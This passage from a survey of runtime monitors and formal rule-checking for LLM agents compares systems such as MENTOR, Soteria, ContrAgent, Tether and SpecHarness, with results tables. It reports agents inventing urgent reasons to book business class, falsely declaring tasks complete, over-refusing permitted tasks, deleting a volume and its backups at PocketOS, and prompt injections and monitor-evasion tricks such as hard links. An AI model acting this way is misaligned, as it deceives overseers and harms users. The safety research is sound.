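*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that when a monitor only blocks tool calls, agents may keep proposing blocked calls and never finish the task. Its system therefore also suggests what to do next. Before deployment, it turns a written manual into temporal rules and builds a game between the agent and its environment, much as GR(1) synthesis does. At each point in the game, it marks which tools would lead to a violation and which would make progress.

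Their main example is a manual for booking business trips. An agent must check the distance before it books anything, which the paper writes with weak until:

¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance

MENTOR tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The agent must not book a flight if the distance is below 500 km. Another rule requires a successful booking before the agent finishes, so it can't comply by doing nothing. A solver handles constraints on arguments, such as the rule that the agent can book business class only if it has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat.

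Whether an "urgent reason" exists depends on what someone has written, so a formula alone cannot detect one. MENTOR uses a second language model, the labeller, to turn the task and the tools' replies into propositions. Anand and colleagues observed unshielded agents inventing urgent reasons to book business class. The shield can prevent this only if the labeller detects that no such reason exists. Even with perfect labels, the printed rules would allow an agent to book the same traveller on both a train and a flight to Chicago.

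*Soteria* does part of the checking before the agent carries out its plan, because blocking a call may come too late. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and only then finds that the policy rules out every replacement. Each call has obeyed the rules, but the customer has no flight. Soteria has the agent write a complete plan as a small program with branches. The automated verifier Dafny then checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy.

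In one example, the policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The agent's plan checks the booking time but not whether the customer has already flown, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool. If the planner cannot produce a fully verified plan within its retry limit, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. A monitor still checks every call during execution, since the agent may depart from the plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

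The proof assumes that each tool's output satisfies the postcondition in its contract, so Soteria aborts the run if an output violates it. People checked the rules by hand against each clause of the policy, but one published rule requires only that a refund amount depend on data from the customer's reservation. A refund of ten times the fare would satisfy this rule, so another rule has to specify the amount.

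| System | Tests | Main result | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Retail and airline service tasks from τ-bench | 100% conformance, up from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 | The rules, the solver, a fixed set of tools and the developers' database functions |
| MENTOR | Three benchmarks covering eight domains | Shielded small open-weight models complied better than unshielded commercial ones | The rules, the game construction, the solver and the labeller |
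| Soteria | 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models | 100% conformance, against at most 93% for other methods | The rules, the tool contracts, the verifier and the monitor |

These checks did not make the agents less useful overall. Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. An agent that receives a refusal with an explanation can often find a permitted way to finish the task.

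### ContrAgent's results

ContrAgent, the monitor from the refund example, also checks tool calls. Xiao and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks. In the only live test, SOPBench, an agent must follow a standard operating procedure in one of seven settings, such as a bank or a library. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly leaves undone. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

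| Set-up | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Agent with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent raised safety from 32% to 98%, but the agent that scored 32% had never seen the procedure. A company would normally include its rules in the prompt, and that alone brought safety to 94%. Compared with prompting, ContrAgent added four percentage points of safety. It also added 26 points of success, because the prompted agent refused many tasks that the procedure allowed.

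The ContrAgent monitor's advantage over prompting grew with the number of rules. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules, but 18% with ten or more, where the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. ContrAgent also depended less on model quality. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety was 45% under prompting and 98% under ContrAgent, although success under ContrAgent fell to 68%. ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task, compared with 0.9 seconds for the longer prompt and 1.3 seconds for the second model.

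It did worse on recorded SOPBench runs, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs overall. It caught only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that reached 98% safety in the live test. At that rate, safety in the live test would have reached only about 69%. The recorded runs must therefore contain a different mix of violations, and the 98% does not apply to them. False alarms were rare. For 19 of the 23 models, it flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs.

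### What tool calls leave out

The attacks and records that ContrAgent missed show what its vocabulary lacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and other text that an agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, and the ContrAgent monitor reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which would not be available in real use.

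In 82% of the missed attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call, so a monitor that only blocks forbidden calls had nothing to block. Some of these attacks distracted the agent from its task, and others caused it to include the attacker's message in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were legitimate values. For example, an injected message might cause an agent to pay a genuine supplier an invoice that the company has already settled. The tool and the payee are both acceptable, and the payment is wrong only because it is a duplicate.

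Facts in a database are also unavailable unless a tool call reveals them. For this reason, ContrAgent's 37 rules for τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, leave out policies that depend on database records, and Agent-C needed a function to look up the original payment method.

Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required all four attempts to obey the 37 rules, the score fell to 0% in every domain. This result needs careful interpretation because nearly all the violations were of one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. The checker gave this minor violation the same weight as an unauthorised refund because it had not been given a ranking of the rules by importance.

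ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent interactions. The ones it missed involved the meaning of text rather than the procedure.

A monitor can check free text if another component is added to read it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that organises medical evacuation flights. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and changes the cargo list. The structured cargo field still contains the word "cargo", and only the free text mentions ammunition. None of these calls is a violation by itself, but a protected medical aircraft must not carry ammunition across the line.

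One defense combines separate monitors for location, timing and the meaning of text. In simulations, the three together stopped every attack without an observed false alarm, while any one or two let a substantial share through. The same study found that the protection fails if the monitored set of tools is incomplete or someone can forge the evidence.

### The cost of removing the shell

Since a command shell defeats most rules about tool names, the obvious remedy is to remove it and give the agent a catalogue of specific tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured what this costs. They gave two models the same tasks with different interfaces. TheAgentCompany contains 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The table shows average scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and then GPT-5.5:

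| Interface | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of tools | 44.9%, 45.3% | 41.1%, 39.8% |
| Programs that can use only the catalogue | 52.9%, 45.1% | 40.1%, 37.8% |
| Shell alone | 69.4%, 67.1% | 48.5%, 44.6% |
| Shell and catalogue | 67.2%, 66.3% | 47.2%, 45.5% |

The shell alone scored 22 to 25 points higher than the catalogue on the first benchmark and 5 to 7 points higher on the second. It also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. Adding the catalogue to the shell had no detectable benefit.

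Part of the larger gap on TheAgentCompany may be due to the quality of the tool catalogue. The benchmark has none for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools, and a better one might have performed better. The gap was much smaller on APEX-Agents, where they used the benchmark's own 20 application tools, but its tasks also depend more on professional analysis and less on moving between applications. The scores measure task performance, so they don't measure how much harm the catalogue would have prevented.

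Mak and colleagues recommend shell access where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs limited to a catalogue of actions where security or legal rules require a fixed set. Shell access gives the agent more flexibility but removes much of the information that tool-call monitors use, because every action becomes a call to the same tool, with the real instructions inside a command or script.

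### Looking beneath the command

Tether, the system that follows confidential data from file to file, is designed for this situation. Sistla and colleagues don't try to work out a command's effects from its text. Tether runs the command and observes the effects before they become permanent:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds each outgoing network request.
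2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a server and so on.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
4. It checks these actions against the policy, then either makes the changes permanent and releases the requests or discards them.

Suppose an agent writes a Python script that reads a confidential inventory and sends it to an outside website. A monitor of tool calls might record only "run script". Tether infers an upload because it detects that the process opened the inventory and then connected to the website. It would infer the same if the agent had used a standard command or a newly written tool. The policy's author doesn't have to list these tools, because they all go through the operating system to read a file or send data.

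This narrows the gap between a tool's name and what the tool does. An agent might use any of an endless number of tools, but the list of ways to read a file on one operating system, though long, changes slowly. Someone still has to write that list. Early versions of Tether missed hard links, which give one file two names. Sistla and colleagues found such faults by having another AI agent try to evade the monitor. That agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three rounds of repairs.

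Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. They compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands before they run:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs interrupted, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

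Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because they don't appear in the command line. Tether's perfect score comes from 344 runs that include only actions it can trace and model, which excludes background processes and database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the test does not show how well the policy would perform on unfamiliar work.

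The guarantee relies on the kernel, the tracing software, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the translation into actions, Lean and the files' labels. The machine-checked proofs cover only what happens after the translation. If Tether misses a system call that copies a secret, the secret can leak even though the proof still holds for the recorded actions.

### Effects whose meaning stays hidden

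Tether can detect that an agent changed a file but cannot judge the change. An agent asked to repair a login page has to edit the page's code. It could fix the fault or add a backdoor, and either would appear as a write to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues report that judging 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires reading the content. They suggest adding language-model classifiers for these cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifiers.

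Tether also cannot observe the effects of a request on another company's computers. At PocketOS, it would have recorded the deletion as data sent to Railway, and it would have recorded a change to a web domain through the same API as the same kind of action with the same destination. The proxy can record a request's method and address, but the 11 actions do not include those details, and the current version decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services. A policy that allowed the agent to manage domains at Railway could therefore have allowed the deletion too.

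Tether might still have helped earlier, because the benchmark policy prevents an agent from reading anything labelled "secret". If somebody had labelled the file containing the token, the agent could not have read it. But the file was unrelated to the task, so its owner might easily have overlooked it.

*L3M* (2026) takes the opposite approach and requires each tool to declare its effects. A network tool, for instance, needs a token that names the hosts it may contact, and the system checks every address against that list. The harness, the software that runs the agent, will not start if a tool is labeled as easier to undo than its declared effects allow. This works well for tools written within the system, including new ones. An outside service can still do more than its declaration covers, as Railway's API did when it erased the backups along with the volume.

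### False alarms from general rules

Nobody can write a separate rule for every tool, so a few general ones, such as "no destructive action without approval", are an appealing alternative. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tests five such rules on recorded runs. They cover destructive actions, removal of protections, payments, outbound data transfers, and changes to devices or settings. In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

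The cause was missing information in the recordings. The first rule can be written as:

G(destructive → O approved)

Here O means "at this step or some earlier one". The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so "O approved" is false at every step. The formula therefore reduces to G ¬destructive, which forbids every destructive action, whether or not anyone would have approved it. The effect was worst in banking, where attackers and ordinary customers both move money. The rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks there but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

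A system that recorded approvals could do much better with the same formula if its grounding was sound. Kekatos and colleagues at first recognised approvals by looking for fragments of words, such as "ack" for "acknowledge", and so mistakenly counted some tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

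More specific rules also helped, such as one that checks where a payee's details came from. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this rule by planting one line of text, which worked in 94% to 99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to accept the details only if they came from the lookup that should have produced them.

When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. In 100,000 runs, the five general rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and 29,300 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be genuine. At Tether's measured rates, about one in 48 would be. People who receive mostly false alarms may start approving requests without reading them, which would let attacks through.

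### Checking the condition that matters

Some false alarms arise because a rule checks something easier than the condition its author cares about. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that read a database record, think for a while and then change it. Someone else may have altered the data in the meantime. In their example, an agent plans to publish a snapshot of some data that has passed validation. They compared three checks at the moment of writing:

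| What changed in the meantime | Has anything in the system changed? | Has this record changed? | Is the snapshot still safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot failed validation | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone updated its audit field | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone added a note elsewhere | Block | Allow | Allow |

All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the benchmark's declared conditions covered. The first also blocked every harmless case, and the second blocked 80% of them. The third blocked no harmless cases because it tested the validation result and the other facts that made publication safe.

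The second check also worked only when the system itself recorded which version of the record the agent had read. When Zheng and colleagues took the version number from the model's proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the check allowed the write.

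The most precise check protected against the narrowest range of hazards. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its written conditions did not cover, some of which depended on facts in other tables, the check missed all five.

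## Writing and repairing requirements as new actions appear

A check that misses a hazard nobody wrote down will keep missing it until someone changes the written conditions. If a planner keeps finding new actions, someone has to do this again and again. Suppose PocketOS's agent had worked under a policy that recognised unlisted actions. When the agent proposed to delete a volume through the provider's API, the repair could have gone like this:

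1. The policy has no entry for the call, so a default applies, such as asking a person.
2. Someone gathers evidence about what the call does, perhaps by trying it on a disposable volume.
3. A person or a program revises the rule, for example by adding API deletions to the commands that need a request from the user.
4. Someone with authority approves the revision, and the new rule covers later calls.

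The first step catches only actions the policy can detect as new, so a listed tool called with an unforeseen argument won't trigger the default. Language models can now do much of the drafting in the third step, but it is less clear how much of the approval people should leave to them.

### Refuse, ask or allow

Refusing every unlisted action is safe when doing nothing is safe, but it keeps out useful new tools, which can make an agent much less capable. Asking a person keeps an unlisted action available but takes up their time. Allowing the action makes most sense when somebody can undo its effects.

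Suppose an unlisted call would save a company $20 of work but has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50, so a question that takes $2 of an employee's time is well worth asking. The table compares the defaults:

| Default | Expected result per call |
|---|---|
| Allow | $20 − $50 = −$30 |
| Refuse | $0 |
| Ask an employee who catches every harmful call | $20 − $2 = $18 |
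| Ask an employee who catches half of them | $20 − $2 − $25 = −$7 |
| Allow, with an undo that prevents 95% of the loss | $20 − $2.50 = $17.50 |
| Allow, with an undo that prevents 99% of the loss | $20 − $0.50 = $19.50 |

A reliable undo can be better than asking, and asking a careless reviewer can be worse than refusing.

The 0.1% chance of loss is the least certain number in this calculation. Asking a perfect reviewer saves money on average whenever that chance exceeds 2/50,000, or one in 25,000. Engineers would need about 75,000 runs without such a loss to show that the true rate is lower, and a tool the agent has just written has no runs. They could borrow a rate from similar actions, but the answer depends on which actions they consider similar. If one of the last 10,000 API calls caused a $50,000 loss, the expected loss from the next call is $5. If that call was one of only 20 that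 deleted a volume, the expected loss from the next deletion is $2,500. The planner's own estimate may be no better, since the PocketOS agent apparently guessed that the volume belonged only to staging.

A company can rely less on this probability by basing the default on how large the loss could be and whether anyone could reverse it. But judging an action reversible also requires predicting its effects. Anyone who had counted on PocketOS's backups to undo the loss would have been wrong, because the same call erased them.

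*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) describes SpecHarness, a system whose default depends on the channel an action uses. Where SpecHarness is supposed to check actions before they run, an action it cannot match to a known type produces an error. On a safely isolated channel, such an action may run, but SpecHarness checks its effects before accepting the result. SpecHarness rejects actions on channels it doesn't support. Actions explicitly outside its scope follow the operator's existing policy.

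### Asking for rules before they are needed

A question is worth more if the agent can reuse the answer. If the same issue arises 50 times, asking each time costs $100, whereas asking once for a standing rule costs $2.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested whether agents ask for such rules. Their benchmark gives each of 20 simulated users a set of standing rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which the user never volunteers. The agent first does everyday tasks for the user and can ask questions along the way. The user then goes offline, and the agent faces one later task for each of the 284 rules. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that a helpful agent that didn't know the rule would tend to break it. The table shows the range of scores across eight models:

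| Set-up | Later tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 15.0% to 23.7% |
| Told that it may ask about standing rules | 13.3% to 32.0% |
| Told to ask a question in every session | 18.2% to 32.1% |
| Given the relevant rule | 82.5% to 96.7% |

The agents could usually follow a rule once they knew it, but they rarely found it out. Even when told they could ask, six of the eight models asked about a standing rule in fewer than one session in six. When instructed to ask every time, seven of the eight asked roughly one question per session, but only 6% to 10% of those questions matched a hidden rule.

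The benchmark scores may understate the value of some questions, because the simulated user deflected questions that didn't match a hidden rule, while a real user might have given a useful answer. The rules are also personal preferences rather than safety requirements, but missing safety requirements present the same difficulty because the current task may give no hint of which question to ask.

### Translating a rule into temporal logic

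A rule has to be translated into a formula before a monitor can check it. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues trained a small language model to translate English instructions for robots into temporal logic. Their system explains and rephrases each instruction in 20 ways, generates ten formulas from each version and groups the 200 results by logical equivalence. It then uses a formula from the largest group.

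| Test set | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| Outdoor landmarks | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% |

Voting works well when the translations go wrong in different ways. If each one has an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of 11 will be right about 99% of the time. But if the model consistently mistranslates a phrase, voting will select the wrong formula.

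For the first two test sets, the researchers generated formulas and then had language models express them in English, so every sentence had a correct formula. But someone who writes "get approval before issuing a refund" may not have decided exactly what that means.

A language model can also translate a formula back into English so that its author can review it. But the model may describe what the author probably meant instead of what the formula means. For example, it might translate G(backup → F backup) as "every backup is followed by another", although that formula is true of every trace. Example traces avoid this problem if a program generates them from the formula.

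In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin use example traces to check missions for farm robots. One language model turns a farmer's request into a plan, and another separately turns the same request into a formula. A program generates traces that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter decides whether they match the request. The arbiter can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model from a different company. If the arbiter approves, a model checker tests the plan against the formula.

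Each of the 14 missions was attempted five times, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. All seven failures were in three missions, two of which used vague wording, such as "low" instead of a temperature. In one test, the request was for two carbon dioxide readings of two neighbouring trees, which could mean two in total or two for each tree. The arbiter rejected the first formula's traces, and the model that wrote the formula changed its interpretation of the request.

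### Traces that separate two readings

An author can choose between two formulas more easily by looking at a case where they disagree. The refund rule could mean that one approval covers the whole session:

¬refund W approve

It could also mean that each refund needs a new approval:

(¬refund W approve) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W approve))

| Trace | One approval per session | One approval per refund |
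|---|---|---|
| approve, refund, close | Accepted | Accepted |
| refund, close | Rejected | Rejected |
| approve, refund, refund, close | Accepted | Rejected |

Only the third trace helps the author choose. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes how to find such traces. A program first searches all traces up to a fixed length, starting with the shortest. If the formulas agree on all of them, it can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. If that automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. When the program finds a trace on which they disagree, the author's answer about it eliminates one formula, so choosing among five different candidates takes at most four answers.

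*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses similar traces as feedback to refine a set of candidate formulas. LLMon, the tool in *The Power of Reframing* (2026), has a language model write monitor code for several readings of a requirement. It searches for traces on which the monitors disagree and describes the alternatives in words so the user can choose.

These methods can separate only the readings that someone or something has proposed. Suppose the shop wants refunds never to outnumber approvals. The requirement's author would reject the third trace and so choose the second formula. That formula also rejects "approve, approve, refund, refund, close", which the shop would accept, but nobody sees this trace unless the list includes a candidate that counts approvals.

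### Learning rules from completed runs

People cannot state a rule for a problem they haven't noticed, but a record of what the agent did may reveal it. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, have one language model choose an agent's actions while another, the critic, reviews whole trajectories and proposes new rules. Each rule requires or forbids an action under some condition. An example from the video game Minecraft is:

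G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

This stops the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe. The critic looks for actions that produced error messages and for wasteful repetition. It also looks for states in which the existing rules allow no action, and can then relax those rules.

LogicGuard raised the completion rate on 100 simulated household tasks from 47% to 72%. The critic reviewed the failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%.

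LogicGuard can add to its vocabulary as well as its rules. For the household tasks, it creates new propositions when it detects new actions or observations in exploratory runs. Even so, failures on these tasks most often occurred because the propositions could not easily express the right rule. In one example, the agent has to put four plates into four boxes with at least one in each, and the critic would need a formula that allows all 24 arrangements.

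LogicGuard's critic looks for behaviour that fails or wastes effort. An agent can also complete a task efficiently while following a policy that is itself wrong, and then someone has to supply the correction. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, study this case and define a policy gap as:

Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Here σ is the current state, including the conversation and the database, and a is a tool call with its arguments. π_spec is the written policy, and π_req is the policy the organisation wants. Each policy only permits or denies a in state σ, so the definition does not directly cover duties, such as sending a confirmation after a refund. A pair (σ, a) that only π_spec permits is a single-step version of S minus D, and a pair that only π_req permits is a single-step version of D minus S.

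Choi and colleagues took their gaps from mistakes in a customer-service benchmark, where the expected answers contradicted the written policy. They treated the expected answers as what the organisation wanted and found three types of gap:

- **Ambiguous scope:** An airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. The agent treats these as the only valid reasons, but the airline meant to include other unforeseen circumstances.
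- **Missing exception:** A shop's customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. The shop would also replace a broken item with an identical one, but the policy does not mention this.
- **False dependency:** An airline compensates customers for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel their flight. The airline meant to compensate them either way.

After each test task, PolicyBank receives a pass or fail and a developer's explanation of what the agent should have done. A language model then adds or revises an entry for the relevant use of a tool, and the agent can look up that entry in later tasks. The table shows success rates on 30 new tasks that depend on the gaps:

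| Model and setting | Written policy only | With PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 78% |

In the first of these settings, the agent scored 90% with human-written clarifications, so PolicyBank closed 82% of the difference. The agent was less consistent with PolicyBank, succeeding in all four attempts at a task 48% of the time, compared with 87% with the human clarifications. When PolicyBank received only a pass or fail, the agent's single-attempt score was 31%, so much of the improvement depended on a person explaining what was wrong.

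In all three examples, the written policy is too strict, so the results provide little evidence about whether PolicyBank can close a gap that lets harmful actions through.

### Revising assumptions and action descriptions

A robot's rules can also stop working when the world or the robot changes. Meng and colleagues describe a robot that carries a cup between two tables. Its specification assumes that the cup can become empty only on a table, and forbids empty cups in one area. While the robot is carrying a full cup towards that area, the cup becomes empty. INPROVF first relaxes the failed assumption to allow what happened. The language model then proposes new skills, each with preconditions and expected results. If the GR(1) check shows that the robot still cannot complete its task, a program explains the failure in plain English, for example by naming the safety constraint a skill would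 violate, and the model tries again.

Here, a new skill returns the robot to the region it started from by a different route, so it can put the cup down and wait for a refill. Across the 12 violations, INPROVF succeeded in 35 of 36 runs (97%), compared with 72% without the feedback. An older method that did not use a language model did not finish any of the larger examples within 50 minutes.

INPROVF lets a robot use an unlisted action once the action has a formal description, and the robot's safety constraints still apply. But the tool assumes that the description is accurate. For example, if the route back is too narrow for the robot, the specification may still be realisable even though the real robot gets stuck.

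*Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) deals with descriptions that become inaccurate over time. In its example, a robot patrols four waypoints, numbered 0 to 3, and an obstacle appears between 0 and 1. The robot keeps a log of what changed after each action. When an action has failed too often in the recent log, a program writes a new description from the failures and gives later ones more weight. Suppose the last four attempts to move from 0 to 1 went like this:

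| Failed attempt | Where the robot ended up | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | Waypoint 3 | 1 |
| Second | Waypoint 3 | 2 |
| Third | Waypoint 0 | 3 |
| Fourth | Waypoint 0 | 4 |

Waypoint 3 scores 1 + 2 = 3 and waypoint 0 scores 3 + 4 = 7. The new description therefore predicts that the action will leave the robot at waypoint 0. A planner can then change the patrol so the robot goes from 0 to 3 to 1.

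This method suits an action that can fail several times without serious harm. It would be a poor way to discover that api_delete destroys data, unless someone first ran the action on disposable copies. The log also records only changes in the robot's model of its surroundings, so a side effect that the model does not track will never appear in the new description.

### Shared blind spots and loosened rules

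The main objection to letting a language model write rules is that it may overlook the same hazards as the planner. Suppose each overlooks 10% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook a given hazard 1% of the time. If the rule-writing model overlooks 80% of the hazards that the planner misses, this rises to 8%.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried to keep their models independent by letting the planner and the formula writer compare only the number of tasks in the mission. They found that sharing even trivial additional information introduced bias. But separate models can still miss the same problem. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with this request counted as a success in all five attempts. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that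 apply to every mission, such as staying inside the field.

A model may also loosen rules so that the agent can finish its tasks. LogicGuard removes a rule if the agent triggers it more than a set number of times. This is reasonable for a rule about duplicate pickaxes, because the rule might be wrong. If the same procedure applied to a rule against deleting customer data, the agent could remove the rule by repeatedly trying to break it. Gokhale and colleagues distinguish safety rules, which experts write, from performance rules, which the critic learns, so an operator could exempt the safety rules from removal.

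After feedback about the insurance policy, PolicyBank broadened the acceptable reasons for cancelling too far, without any pressure from the agent. The change fixed the related tasks but also allowed a refund for a voluntary cancellation, which the airline did not want. Later feedback led PolicyBank to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The mistake occurred in testing, but a live system would have paid the refund.

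### Who may change the rules

One reply to these objections is to stop the agent from judging its own work. In SpecHarness, the agent can propose actions and ask to finish, but a separate program decides whether the agent has met its obligations. For example, if a task requires a data file, an approved checker has to confirm properties such as the file's location, shape and data type, because the agent's statement that the file is ready does not count.

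Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness on 87 tasks with seven models, and the average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of runs that the system accepted as complete but that failed the official tests fell from 28.7% to 6.9%. When they removed the rule that only approved evidence can establish completion, that share rose to 25.3%. Some of the improvement in pass rates comes from the feedback SpecHarness gives the agent and the chances to repair its work.

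This arrangement prevents an agent from declaring success too early, but a language model still extracts the requirements from the task. An audit matched the extracted requirements to 573 of the 585 official tests, although only 406 matches were precise. Requirements that SpecHarness cannot check reliably remain advice to the agent. If the task description leaves out an important requirement, the separate program cannot enforce it.

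Human approval can catch some of these omissions. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues against accepting model-written properties at face value, because subtle flaws could undermine the guarantees a monitor is supposed to provide. He recommends combining generation by a model, refinement by people and formal validation.

The approver needs to see what a revision changes, and the procedure for separating two readings can show this by comparing the old rule with the new one. For the airline, it could produce a trace in which a customer cancels voluntarily and receives a refund that the old rule would have denied. An employee is more likely to notice the problem in this trace than in a formula or a paragraph of policy. Approvals also need to expire when their basis changes. SpecHarness does this for completed obligations. In a test with 248 changes to files and other dependencies,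 it withdrew every result that a change had made out of date.

An operator can reduce the number of approvals by letting a model tighten rules but not loosen them. A revision only tightens a rule if every trace the new version accepts was also acceptable under the old one:

S_new ⊆ S_old

As with a change to a permission policy, a program can check that a revision only tightens a specification by searching for a trace that satisfies the new formula and violates the old one. Adding API deletions to PocketOS's git rule would pass this check, because the new rule would accept only some of the traces that the old one did. Relaxing an assumption, as INPROVF does, can also tighten a specification of the form A → G, because the robot then has to meet its guarantees in more situations.

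The restriction would have blocked the changes PolicyBank needed, since all three types of gap required a looser rule. Under a permit-only policy, it would also block every new tool. Repeated tightening can eventually leave an agent with no permitted actions, as sometimes happened with LogicGuard's critic, and a stricter rule can be dangerous, as with the lock on the braking systems at Warsaw. An operator could let the model tighten ordinary rules by itself and require a person to approve any loosening, as well as any tightening that might block an emergency action.
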